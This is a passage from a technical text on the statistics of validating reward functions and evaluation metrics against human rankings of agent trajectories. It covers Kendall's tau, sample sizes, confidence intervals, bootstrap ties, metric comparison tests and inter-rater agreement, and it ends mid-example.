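A threshold for ties can match the person's verdicts on P, Q and Q+. With scores of 0 for Q, 0.5 for P and 1 for Q+, and a threshold of 0.6, P ties with both of the others while Q+ still beats Q. But this treats the gap as a small difference in quality, and it fails when P has an improved version too. Let P+ be P with a fainter scratch. The person prefers P+ to P and Q+ to Q, and cannot choose between either version of P and either version of Q. To match all six verdicts with a threshold ε, P+ must score at least ε above P but less than ε above Q, so Q must score higher than P. Likewise, Q+ must score at least ε above Q but less than ε above P, so P must score higher than Q. Both cannot be true, so no scores and threshold can match more than five of the six verdicts, and tie correction cannot represent this kind of incomparability.

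The simplest remedy is to let people answer "I can't compare these" as well as "these are equal", and to leave the incomparable pairs out of the calculation. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows this because it accepts missing pairs. In the example, only two pairs remain, P+ with P and Q+ with Q, and a metric that orders both correctly has a coefficient of 1. But the metric still assigns numbers to P and Q, and an agent that maximises those numbers will trade speed against scratches at a rate the person never endorsed. The coefficient should therefore be reported with the number of pairs left out, here four of the six.

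## How many ranked trajectories does a check need?

A coefficient computed on 12 trajectories measures agreement on those 12, but researchers usually want to know how well a metric would agree with people on other trajectories of the same kind. A second set of 12 would give a different value. How much the value varies between sets depends mainly on the number of trajectories, and the much larger number of pairs is a poor guide to it. Showing that a metric does better than chance takes fewer trajectories than measuring how good it is or choosing the better of two metrics.

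### What a worthless metric can score

If there are no ties, a metric unrelated to the human ranking is equally likely to put n trajectories in any of the n! possible orders. Four trajectories have 24 possible orders and only one matches the human order, so an unrelated metric has a 1 in 24 chance of reaching a tau of 1. Three other orders have a single discordant pair, which gives a tau of 0.67. The reward function in the car example had a tau of 0.67 on four items, and an unrelated metric would do at least that well in 4 of 24 cases, or one in six. With five trajectories, 14 of the 120 orders have two or fewer discordant pairs, so an unrelated metric would reach a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time.

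For larger sets it is easier to work with the variance of tau. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, obtain it in a few steps. Take the trajectories in the human order, best first. For the j-th trajectory, count how many of the j − 1 better ones the metric ranks below it. In a random order this count is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or any other whole number up to j − 1, and it does not depend on the earlier counts. The number of discordant pairs, D, is the sum of all the counts. A count with j equally likely values has a variance of (j² − 1)/12, and adding these up from 1 to n gives

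variance of D = n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 72.

Without ties, tau equals 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)), so

variance of tau = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

The standard deviation of a worthless metric's score is 0.41 for five trajectories, 0.22 for 12 and 0.13 for 30. The distribution is close to normal once n is moderately large, so on 12 trajectories about 95% of worthless metrics score between −0.43 and 0.43. This means a worthless metric can easily match the human order on anywhere from 28% to 72% of the pairs by chance.

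A metric with few distinct values needs more trajectories. The two-valued metric from the discussion of ties separated the better five of ten trajectories from the worse five. There are 252 ways to choose five trajectories from ten, so a random even split has a 1 in 252 chance of doing this. A random ordering without ties has a 1 in 3.6 million chance of matching the full human order of ten. The collision detector correctly flagged one of ten trajectories and had a gamma of 1, but a detector that flags one trajectory at random has a 1 in 10 chance of the same result.

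Valz and McLeod also give the variance of D when one of the two rankings has ties. It is n(n − 1)(2n + 5), minus t(t − 1)(2t + 5) for each group of t tied trajectories, all divided by 72. With two tied groups of five, the variance falls from 31.3 to 22.9. But the standard deviation of tau-b rises from 0.25 to 0.29, because tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties.

### Why 66 pairs are not 66 observations

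With twelve trajectories, a worthless metric's tau has a standard deviation of 0.22. The trajectories form 66 pairs, but these are not 66 independent tests of the metric. If they were, tau would be the average of 66 independent values of +1 or −1, and its standard deviation would be only 1/√66, or 0.12.

The pairs are not independent because they share trajectories. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C. If the metric agrees on both pairs, it must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no new information. Three trajectories have six possible orders, and all three pairs are concordant in only one of them. If the pairs were independent, there would be eight possible combinations of outcomes, with all three pairs concordant in one.

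A single mistake can also affect many pairs. Suppose a metric ranks 12 trajectories in the same order as a person, except that it puts the person's last choice first. That trajectory is in the wrong order relative to each of the other 11, so tau is (55 − 11)/66, or 0.67. An analysis that treats the pairs as independent would count 11 errors, although the metric misjudged one trajectory.

The table compares the two calculations for a worthless metric. The last column gives the number of independent pairs that would produce the correct standard deviation.

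| Trajectories | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau | Standard deviation if pairs were independent | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 20 |
| 30 | 435 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 60 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 217 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of trajectories, n, but the equivalent number of independent pairs grows roughly in proportion to n and is a little above 2n for large sets. A researcher who treated all the pairs as independent would call any tau beyond ±0.24 on 12 trajectories statistically significant at the 5% level, but a metric unrelated to the human ranking would produce a tau that extreme about 30% of the time.

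Researchers can obtain independent pairs by using each trajectory only once. Sorting 12 trajectories by comparing them two at a time can take 29 comparisons or more, and the resulting ranking is about as informative as 20 independent pairs. Thirty comparisons between 60 different trajectories provide 30 independent pairs and reduce the standard deviation for a worthless metric from 0.22 to 0.18, but someone has to watch 60 recordings instead of 12. Separate pairs therefore suit short clips from simulations that take little compute, while a full ranking suits trajectories that take a long time to produce or watch.

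The same problem arises when researchers average over runs. If they test 16 policies on 100 tasks each and correlate the policies' average scores with average human ratings, they have 1,600 trajectories but only 16 points in the correlation. More tasks make each point more precise, but with 16 points, a worthless metric's tau still has a standard deviation of about 0.19.

### Intervals for a coefficient above zero

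The null variance is enough to test whether a result could be due to chance, but estimating how precise the result is requires a confidence interval. This is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. Here the true value is the tau the metric would have on an unlimited supply of similar trajectories.

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, give a method that relies on a variance formula from Fieller, Hartley and Pearson (1957). Because tau cannot exceed 1, a high coefficient has more room to be wrong downwards than upwards. The method therefore first stretches the scale with Fisher's transformation,

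z = ½ × ln((1 + tau) / (1 − tau)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. On this scale the variance is approximately 0.437/(n − 4), whatever the value of tau. A 95% interval for z is

z ± 1.96 × √(0.437 / (n − 4)),

and converting both ends back to tau gives the interval for tau.

For a tau of 0.67 on 12 trajectories, z is 0.81. Its standard error is the square root of 0.437/8, or 0.234, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.46. The interval for z runs from 0.35 to 1.27, and the interval for tau from about 0.34 to 0.85, which corresponds to pairwise accuracies of 67% to 93%. The result is compatible with either of those accuracies, but an engineer would probably trust a reward function that gets 93% of pairs right and rewrite one that gets 67% right.

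Bonett and Wright also calculated how many observations one needs for an interval of a given width, measured from its lower to its upper end. These are their figures for 95% intervals for tau:

| Expected tau | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65 | 143 | 560 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 99 | 382 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 49 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 27 | 93 |

Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many trajectories. The interval from 0.34 to 0.85 is 0.51 wide, so 12 trajectories are far fewer than even the number in the first column for a coefficient around 0.7.

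The table gives larger sample sizes for Spearman's rho than for Kendall's tau mostly because the two coefficients are on different scales. For an expected value of 0.7 and an interval width of 0.2, it gives 129 trajectories for rho and 49 for tau. On normally distributed data, however, a rho of 0.69 corresponds to a tau of 0.5, for which the table gives 99. A width of 0.2 on the tau scale also covers more than 0.2 on the rho scale.

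Ruling out chance takes fewer trajectories. By the same approximations, if a metric's true tau is 0.5, about 16 trajectories give an 80% chance of a result above the range that random rankings usually produce. If the true tau is 0.2, which means 60% pairwise accuracy, it takes about 90. The robot reward models that Tian and colleagues tested on tool use had accuracies of 52 to 62%, so a small set of trajectories could not reliably distinguish them from random guessing.

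The interval formula applies only to data without ties, and its variance is accurate only for values of tau between −0.8 and 0.8. Bonett and Wright cite a finding by Long and Cliff that the method works reasonably well with more than ten observations, so a set of 12 is barely large enough. Bonett and Wright also assume that human quality and metric score would follow a joint normal distribution if each scale were suitably stretched or compressed. Under that assumption, errors are spread over all trajectories, and most are small.

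A metric with rare but severe errors violates this assumption. Suppose 9% of trajectories exploit a loophole, and people rank these below all the others while the metric ranks them above. Within each group, the two rankings agree. A pair of trajectories is discordant if exactly one of them exploits the loophole. The probability of this is 2 × 0.09 × 0.91, or 0.16, so the true tau is 0.67. But a random sample of 12 has a 0.91¹², or 32%, chance of containing no such run, in which case tau is 1. With one such run tau is 0.67, with two it is 0.39 and with three it is 0.18. Across samples of 12, the standard deviation of tau is 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that the formula implies for a true tau of 0.67. When tau is 1, Fisher's transformation is infinite, so the formula gives no interval.

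No formula based on tau and n alone can be exact. Daniels and Kendall (1947), in *The Significance of Rank Correlations Where Parental Correlation Exists*, note that the true tau does not completely determine how the sample value varies. Hoffding (1947), in *On the Distribution of the Rank Correlation Coefficient-Tau*, shows that the distribution also depends on the probability that, in a group of three, one member is concordant with both of the others. If errors cluster on a few trajectories, as in the loophole example, a trajectory that is discordant with one other is likely to be discordant with many.

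Daniels and Kendall show that, for any data without ties, the variance is at most 2(1 − tau²)/n, where tau is the true value. With a tau of 0.67 and 12 trajectories, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.30, so the loophole example is close to the worst case. A researcher who suspects rare, severe errors should treat the usual interval as too narrow.

### Resampling creates artificial ties

The bootstrap is a popular way to compute a confidence interval without assuming normality. It treats the observed trajectories as the whole population. It draws a sample of the same size from them with replacement, computes the coefficient, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval.

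Drawing with replacement makes some trajectories appear more than once. A sample of 12 drawn from 12 contains about eight different trajectories on average, and the probability that it contains no repeats is about 1 in 19,000. Two copies of one trajectory have the same human rank and the same metric score, so they form a tied pair even if the original data had no ties. On average, 5.5 of the 66 pairs in a sample are two copies of the same trajectory.

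The effect of these ties depends on the coefficient. Tau-a counts them in its denominator, so the bootstrap values are centred on (n − 1)/n times the original. With 12 trajectories, a tau-a of 0.67 shrinks to an average of 0.61. If the metric matches the person's ordering on all 66 pairs, the 95% bootstrap interval reaches only about 0.97, which excludes the observed value of 1. Tau-b avoids this shrinkage by leaving out pairs tied in both rankings, but with perfect agreement every bootstrap sample has a tau-b of 1, so the interval has zero width. Tie-aware accuracy counts each artificial tie as a correct prediction, so an accuracy of 0.50 rises to an average of 0.54.

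*Resampling Procedures with Empirical Beta Copulas* (Kiriliouk, Segers and Tsukahara, 2019) describes a smoothed version that avoids ties. It also picks a trajectory at random, but then replaces the trajectory's human and metric ranks with random values near them. For a rank r out of n, the new value comes from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with parameters r and n + 1 − r and mean r/(n + 1). The procedure draws the human and metric values separately. After n draws, it ranks the new values and computes the coefficient. Two copies of one trajectory no longer tie, but they are as likely to be discordant as concordant, so the smoothed samples still pull a high coefficient towards zero.

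When the data have several dimensions, researchers must also decide which to resample. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) studies this choice for automatic scores of text summaries. In its data, several summarization systems each summarize the same documents, much as several robot policies might each attempt the same tasks. Researchers can resample only the documents, only the systems, or both.

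They tested each choice by randomly splitting both the systems and the documents into halves. They computed a 95% interval for a metric's Pearson correlation on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. For correlations between system averages, intervals from redrawing only documents contained the new value in 58 to 70% of cases, depending on the data set. Redrawing both systems and documents raised this to 82 to 98%. The test is demanding because the correlation on the second half has its own sampling error. Still, the gap between the methods shows how much an interval can understate uncertainty when it treats the tested systems as the only ones of interest. If a robotics researcher redraws only tasks, the interval applies to the policies already in the study and doesn't account for the uncertainty of extending the result to new ones.

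### Two experiments on the number of trajectories

Muslimani and colleagues tested how many trajectories the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs in Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's aim is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. In place of an expert's ranking, they ranked trajectories by the number of steps without hunger.

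The experiment used 54 reward functions, of which 31 were written by people for an earlier study and 23 were additions and variants. The researchers computed each function's TAC on a set of 1,200 trajectories and again on a smaller subset, which they drew from low-, medium- and high-scoring runs. They then used Kendall's tau to measure the agreement between the two lists of 54 coefficients. They repeated the procedure 50 times for each subset size.

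| Trajectories in subset | Average correlation with the 1,200 | Standard deviation | Pairs of reward functions in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 | 0.131 | 10% |
| 12 | 0.828 | 0.105 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.930 | 0.036 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.979 | 0.009 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.992 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

The last column gives the share of discordant pairs implied by the average correlation, ignoring ties. Muslimani and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen set of trajectories, such as the 12 in their user study, can still provide reliable estimates.

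The experiment tests whether the order of reward functions is stable, not whether any single coefficient is precise. If a subset contains easy comparisons, every function's TAC may be 0.2 higher on it than on the 1,200. The two lists would then have a correlation of 1, because the order is the same, even though every coefficient is off by 0.2. All 54 functions are evaluated on the same trajectories, so they partly share errors of this kind, and the experiment cannot detect the shared part. Its result is therefore compatible with an interval of 0.34 to 0.85 for one function.

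The stability also depends on how much the functions differ in quality. Ranking 54 functions is easier when some are good and others are terrible than when all are serious candidates, so an engineer choosing between two similar drafts should expect more reversals than 9%. The spread in correlation between subsets matters too, because the engineer has only one subset. With 12 trajectories, a correlation one standard deviation below the average is 0.72, which corresponds to reversing 14% of pairs. Going from 12 to 25 trajectories cuts the spread by about two thirds.

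Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result with their Gran Turismo system, which uses TAC to filter reward functions before training. The filter kept five of ten candidates in each iteration. The vision-language model then compared the five trained agents in all ten pairs, and the next iteration's filter used these preferences as data.

The filter is useful only if a higher TAC before training predicts a better agent after training. To test this, the researchers pooled all 400 preferences from their experiments and drew random subsets of different sizes. They computed each reward function's TAC on each subset, then predicted that the vision-language model would prefer the agent whose reward function had the higher TAC in each of the 400 pairs of trained agents. The predictions were clearly better than random guessing only once a subset contained around 100 preferences.

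The system itself never had that many. It collected ten preferences per iteration over at most four iterations, and it applied the filter before collecting each new batch. The filter therefore had no preferences to work with in the first iteration, ten in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues call the result concerning and conclude that the filter was unlikely to have helped much.

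Accounting for the dependence between pairs makes the comparison worse for the system. Its first ten preferences were all the pairs among five agents. If those preferences formed a consistent ranking, a worthless reward function's TAC on them would have a standard deviation of 0.41. Ten preferences drawn at random from all 400 come mostly from different iterations and different agents, so they are closer to ten independent observations, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The experiment probably also overstates how well the filter works, because the subsets came from the same 400 preferences that the researchers tried to predict, so a larger subset contains more of the answers.

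The two experiments are compatible, although one seems to support using 12 trajectories and the other 100 preferences. Fully ranking 12 trajectories gives 66 preferences, more than twice as many as the racing system's filter ever had. The experiments also have different goals. The first tests whether a small set reproduces the result of a large one under the same reference, and the second tests whether TAC predicts how people or models will judge agents that do not exist yet. That prediction would be hard even with unlimited data if a well-aligned reward function sometimes trains a bad agent.

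### Comparing two metrics on the same trajectories

A check often compares two metrics to see which agrees better with people. Suppose that on 12 trajectories, metric A has a tau of 0.67, with 11 discordant pairs, and metric B has a tau of 0.45, with 18. One trajectory that B misplaces by seven positions could account for the whole difference.

A test of whether one metric correlates better with human rankings than another should keep the two metrics' scores on each trajectory paired, because both correlations come from the same trajectories. If those trajectories happened to be easy to rank, both coefficients are too high, but the difference between them may still be about right. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test because it ignores this pairing. Deutsch and colleagues compared three tests that preserve it.

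The *paired bootstrap* draws trajectories with replacement and computes both coefficients on the same draw. Repeating this gives a distribution of the difference between A's and B's coefficients. If A's coefficient is higher in nearly all draws, this is evidence that A agrees better with the human ranking.

A *permutation test* assumes that the two metrics are equally good, so it does not matter which metric a score came from. It puts both metrics on a common scale, then swaps their scores for each trajectory with probability one half and recomputes the difference between the coefficients. It repeats the swaps and the calculation many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is larger than the one observed. With 12 trajectories there are only 2¹², or 4,096, patterns of swaps, so a computer can go through all of them.

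*Williams' test* is a formula that many machine translation researchers have used. It takes the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, r_A and r_B, and their correlation with each other, r_AB:

t = (r_A − r_B) × √((n − 1)(1 + r_AB)) / √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r_A + r_B)² × (1 − r_AB)³/4),

where K = 1 − r_A² − r_B² − r_AB² + 2 × r_A × r_B × r_AB. One compares the result with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom.

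In the formula, t also depends on the correlation between the two metrics. Suppose n is 12 and the metrics' correlations with the human scores are 0.80 and 0.65. If the metrics correlate at 0.5 with each other, t is 0.80. If they correlate at 0.9, t is 1.74, close to the 1.83 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. When two metrics agree about most trajectories, a small difference in their agreement with people is less likely to be due to chance.

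Williams' test assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that the scores in their summarization data were generally not normal. In their simulations, a permutation test that swapped scores for individual summaries detected real differences more often than the equivalent bootstrap or Williams' test. When they applied the methods to published metrics, the confidence intervals were wide. QAEval and BERTScore beat the much older ROUGE in some settings, but no other metric did so consistently.

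*Exact Comparison of Explanatory Strength of Two Dependent Predictors* (2026), a later paper, supports the same conclusion for Kendall's tau. In its simulations, the paired bootstrap was too conservative and missed real differences when samples were small and the two predictors shared much of their information. A paired-swap test kept its false-positive rate at the intended level and had more power at every sample size. The paper explains that the bootstrap estimates how much the difference varies around its observed value, whereas swapping estimates how much it would vary if there were no true difference. Small samples and similar predictors are typical of reward design, where an engineer may compare two drafts of one reward function on a dozen runs.

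The permutation test gives only an approximate p-value when two metrics have the same true tau but make different kinds of errors, for example if one makes many small errors and the other a few large ones. This is because their scores are then not interchangeable, even though neither metric is better.

### The cost of picking a winner

These calculations assume that the researcher chose the metric, or the two metrics, before seeing the results. But people often try many candidates and report the best, and an automated system can write dozens of reward functions in minutes.

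Suppose someone tests 50 independent, worthless metrics on 12 trajectories. Each metric's tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The largest of 50 values from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best metric will score about 2.25 × 0.22, or 0.5. That is a pairwise accuracy of 75%, the same as the best result for the crowd realism score that Cabrero Daniel and colleagues tested. A single worthless metric gets a tau above 0.43 only about 2.5% of the time, but the probability that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or 72%.

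Ranking more trajectories reduces the problem. The best of 50 worthless metrics scores about 0.8 on five trajectories, 0.3 on 30 and 0.15 on 100. Testing fewer candidate metrics also helps, but the best of ten still averages 0.34 on 12 trajectories and 0.61 on five. The racing system was in a similar position in its second iteration, when it chose among ten reward functions using preferences between five agents.

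Real candidates are rarely independent. Ten similar candidates offer fewer than ten separate chances of a lucky result, so the inflation is smaller. Ma and colleagues found that their language model's reward functions used much the same components. After they adjusted the components' weights, the functions had an average correlation close to 1 with the best function.

Choosing the metric with the highest tau also overstates its quality when the candidates are useful. If 50 metrics all have a true tau of 0.5 and their sampling errors are independent, the highest observed tau on 12 trajectories will be nearly 0.8, even though that metric is no better than the others.

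Comparing every metric with every other also makes false positives likely. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of how to evaluate summaries, analysed the statistical power of comparisons between 20 automatic metrics, which form 190 pairs. If all 20 metrics were equally good, tests at the 5% level would still find, on average, a significant difference in nine or ten of those pairs.

One remedy is to test each candidate against a stricter threshold. With 50 candidates, a one-sided test at 0.1% for each keeps the chance of any false positive at about 5%. On 12 trajectories, passing that test takes a tau of about 0.68. A coefficient of 0.67 is therefore strong evidence against chance for a metric chosen in advance, but only borderline evidence for the best of 50 candidates.

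This threshold is too strict when the candidates resemble each other. A permutation test can account for their similarity. The researcher shuffles the human ranking at random, computes every candidate's coefficient against the shuffled ranking, and records only the highest. After many shuffles, the recorded values show how high the best candidate's coefficient gets by chance. Similar candidates get similar coefficients in each shuffle, so adding them tends to raise the highest value less than adding unrelated candidates would.

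Neither remedy gives an unbiased estimate of how good the winner is. To get one, the researcher has to rank new trajectories and compute the winner's coefficient on those alone. With 36 trajectories, for example, the researcher could use 12 to choose among the candidates and 24 to measure the winner. If the winner's tau is around 0.7, those 24 give an interval about 0.3 wide.

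## What does disagreement among the human rankers do to the result?

Ranking more trajectories makes a coefficient more precise but does not remove errors from the human ranking. Someone who watches two similar runs may pick the worse one through inattention, and a metric that orders the pair correctly then counts as wrong. Spearman (1910) argued that accidental errors of measurement distort correlations in general, and that a longer series of measurements does not remove the distortion. To interpret a coefficient, a researcher therefore also needs to know how well the rankers agree with each other.

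### Human agreement in Gran Turismo

Ma and colleagues measured how often human judges agreed when comparing agents from their racing system. They drew ten iterations at random from their experiments, which gave 100 pairs of trained agents. Ten people who knew the game judged which agent in a pair better followed the instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. Each person labelled 20 to 30 pairs, and at least two people labelled every pair. People agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. The vision-language model agreed with people 74.1% of the time given both the video and the recorded trajectory data, 71.5% with the data alone and 63.0% with the video alone.

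Ma and colleagues write that the human figure can be seen as an upper bound for the model. To test this, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each label is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.785,

which gives p ≈ 0.88. A perfect metric would agree with a person whenever the person is right, which is 88% of the time. The 78.5% is lower because it suffers from the errors of two people. It is the score of a metric that makes as many errors as one person, and a better metric can exceed it.

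The same reasoning gives an estimate of the model's accuracy. If the model is right with probability q, it agrees with a person with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Setting this to 0.741 gives q ≈ 0.82, compared with p ≈ 0.88 for a person. With only 100 pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

A constant p is unrealistic, because some pairs are obvious and others are close. At the opposite extreme, suppose everyone ranks the same 57% of pairs correctly and guesses at random on the other 43%. Two people then agree on 0.57 + 0.43/2 = 0.785 of the pairs, and a perfect metric agrees with a person on the same share. In this case Ma and colleagues' upper bound is correct. If people are equally skilled and rank every pair correctly at least half the time, a perfect metric agrees with a person on between 78.5% and 88% of pairs.

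Errors that people share are a more serious problem. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs, each person picks the better agent only 12% of the time. Agreement between people is still 78.5%, because they agree on these pairs as often as on the rest, though mostly on the wrong answer. But a perfect metric agrees with them only 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of the time, which is less than the vision-language model does, while a metric with the same bias as the people reaches 88%. The racing study could contain such a bias, because its human judges saw only video and might all have missed a light collision that the recorded data would show.

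### Spearman's correction and why it fits tau only roughly

Spearman's remedy was to estimate the size of the errors by measuring the same things repeatedly, and then to correct the correlation for them:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human scores)

The *reliability* of a measurement is the correlation between two independent repetitions of it. *Correction for attenuation* gives a version of the formula that instead uses the correlation between the measurement and the true value, and reliability is the square of that correlation. Both the version that uses reliability and the one in the paper assume that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values.

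A reward function gives a trajectory the same return every time, so its reliability is 1 and the correction only has to account for the reliability of the human scores. If two people's scores have a correlation of 0.64, a perfect metric would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with either person. An observed correlation of 0.6 therefore becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 after correction.

The corrected value estimates how well the metric would correlate with error-free judgments. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats warnings from a 1996 article by Muchinsky that the correction does not make the measurements predict any better, and that corrected correlations should not be compared with uncorrected ones or used in significance tests.

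For Kendall's tau, the square root of the tau between two people gives the right ceiling only in special cases. In Gran Turismo, the tau between two people is 2 × 0.785 − 1 = 0.57. If every label has the same chance of being right, a perfect metric's tau with one person is √0.57 = 0.76, as Spearman's formula implies. If people all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the metric's tau with one person is only 0.57.

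A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that quality and errors both follow normal distributions and that two people's scores have a correlation of 0.5. Tau is then 0.33 between the two people and 0.50 between a perfect metric and one of them. Spearman's formula gives a ceiling of √0.33 = 0.58 instead of 0.50, so it corrects the perfect metric's tau to 0.87 when the right answer is 1.

The formula fails because a person reverses a pair only when the error is larger than the difference in quality, so the effect on the correlation depends on how many pairs are close. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) derives an approximation for small errors, in which the bias in tau and rho depends on the variance of the errors and on how the true differences between items are distributed near zero. The paper estimates that distribution from the data and subtracts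 the resulting bias. On Swedish income data with 1,000 observations, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 50 to 60%, but it helped less in smaller samples.

A dozen trajectories are too few for such an estimate. A researcher can instead report both the tau between people and its square root as values for the ceiling. Simulation is another option. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* (2018) uses it to show what a given level of agreement implies for any evaluation measure. According to the paper, the same agreement score can come from disputes over minor items or over the most critical ones.

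### Kendall's W for several rankers

When more than two people rank the same trajectories, Kendall's W summarises their agreement in one number. For each trajectory, add up the positions that the m rankers gave it. If the rankers agree, these totals are far apart, and if they don't, the totals are similar. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean. For n trajectories without ties,

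W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if all totals are equal.

Suppose three people rank four trajectories as A B C D, B A C D and A C B D. The rank totals are 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 12 for D, with a mean of 7.5. The sum of squared deviations from that mean, S, is 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, so Kendall's W is 12 × 35/(9 × 60) = 0.78.

W is hard to compare between studies because it depends on the number of rankers. Two people who rank at random have an average W of 0.5, and ten have an average of 0.1. The average Spearman's rho between pairs of rankers does not have this problem, and one can calculate it from W:

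average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1).

In the example, the three rankers have a Kendall's W of 0.78, so the average Spearman's rho between pairs of rankers is (3 × 0.78 − 1)/2 = 0.67. A W of 0.5 corresponds to an average rho of 0 with two rankers and 0.44 with ten.

### One person, the average person and the aggregate

Two methods are common for calculating a metric's agreement with several rankers. The first computes a coefficient with each person and averages the results, which shows how well the metric agrees with a typical individual. More rankers make this average more precise but do not raise the highest value it can reach, because each coefficient still contains one person's errors. The second combines the rankings first, for example by averaging positions, and computes one coefficient with the aggregate. Independent errors partly cancel in the aggregate, so this coefficient can reach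 a higher value.

If one person's rankings have reliability r, the average of k people's rankings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The Pearson correlations in the table are based on this formula and compare a perfect metric with an additional person who is as reliable as the others.

| Two people with each other | Perfect metric with one person | Additional person with the average of five | Perfect metric with the average of five |
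|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

A common mistake is to compare a metric's correlation with the aggregate ranking to the correlation between two people's rankings. In the middle row, a metric no better than one person has a correlation of 0.65 with the aggregate, which looks better than the 0.50 between two people.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) gives figures of each kind. Four people and an automatic judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, labelled 168 images. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa averaged 0.53 between people and ranged from 0.53 to 0.58 between the judge and each person. Between the same judge labels and the majority label, it was 0.73. In a fairer comparison,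 the judge's correlation with the mean of all four people was 0.70, while each person's correlation with the mean of the other three was 0.59 to 0.66. A mean of four is slightly more reliable than a mean of three, but the table's formula suggests that this explains only about 3% of the judge's score. This supports the paper's conclusion that a fifth person would not have been more reliable than the judge.

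Models can agree with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, although other researchers have used human agreement as a ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who each sorted items into two classes with some randomness. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of only 0.16 with each other. The model did better because it always chose the more probable class, while the annotators sometimes chose the less probable one. It could do worse than the annotators if they used information it lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 real systems that exceeded human agreement.

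The choice of ceiling therefore matters. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) uses the average correlation between one person's responses and the aggregate, and notes that models may exceed it. This estimate corresponds roughly to the third column of the table, not the fourth. *Evaluation of taxonomic and neural embedding methods for calculating semantic similarity* (2022) reports a model whose word similarity ratings correlated with human ratings at a rho of 0.76, although the correlation between two people was only 0.67. The paper proposes using the agreement between separate groups of people as the bound, and puts it at 0.93 to 0.95 for nouns. By the square-root rule, even that is slightly too low, since a perfect metric would reach about 0.97.

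### Automatic judges and disputed items

Matching the level of agreement among people is easier when they often disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human annotators on texts from 14 studies, using Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the seven studies with higher reliability, the average alpha among people was 0.61, and all models but the oldest agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the average among people was 0.28, and the same models agreed with people at 0.29 to 0.44. Relative to the human average, these models did better in the second group, even though they agreed with people less.

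Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, looked for the same pattern within a single data set. For each item, five people and a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judged whether one sentence followed from another. Across all items, alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the majority judgments of the people and the model. These values were 0.04 and 0.37 on the items that divided people most, and 1.00 and 0.83 on the 58% of items where all five people agreed.

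The 1.00 results from how the items were selected, so the difference of 0.17 exaggerates how much better people are than the model. But the model still disagreed with all five people on 11% of those unanimous items, which the overall alpha of 0.72 does not show. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items with different levels of human certainty. Results for a trajectory metric need the same breakdown, because reversing a pair that everyone finds obvious is much stronger evidence against the metric than reversing a pair that divides people.

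Noisy labels also make good and bad metrics look more alike. If labels are right with probability p, the measured difference between two metrics' accuracies is 2p − 1 times the true difference. A true difference of 20 points becomes about 15 when p = 0.88 and 4 when p = 0.6. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise argues that experts and non-experts may be indistinguishable when labels are this uncertain.

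*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) still treats agreement between people as the standard. It reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and people, against 88.9% between people, and infers that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with each other. The figures support that inference, but if people's errors are independent and equally likely on every item, a perfect judge would have agreed with people 94% of the time.

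### Majorities that form no order

Combining rankings by majority vote can fail even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three people rank three trajectories:

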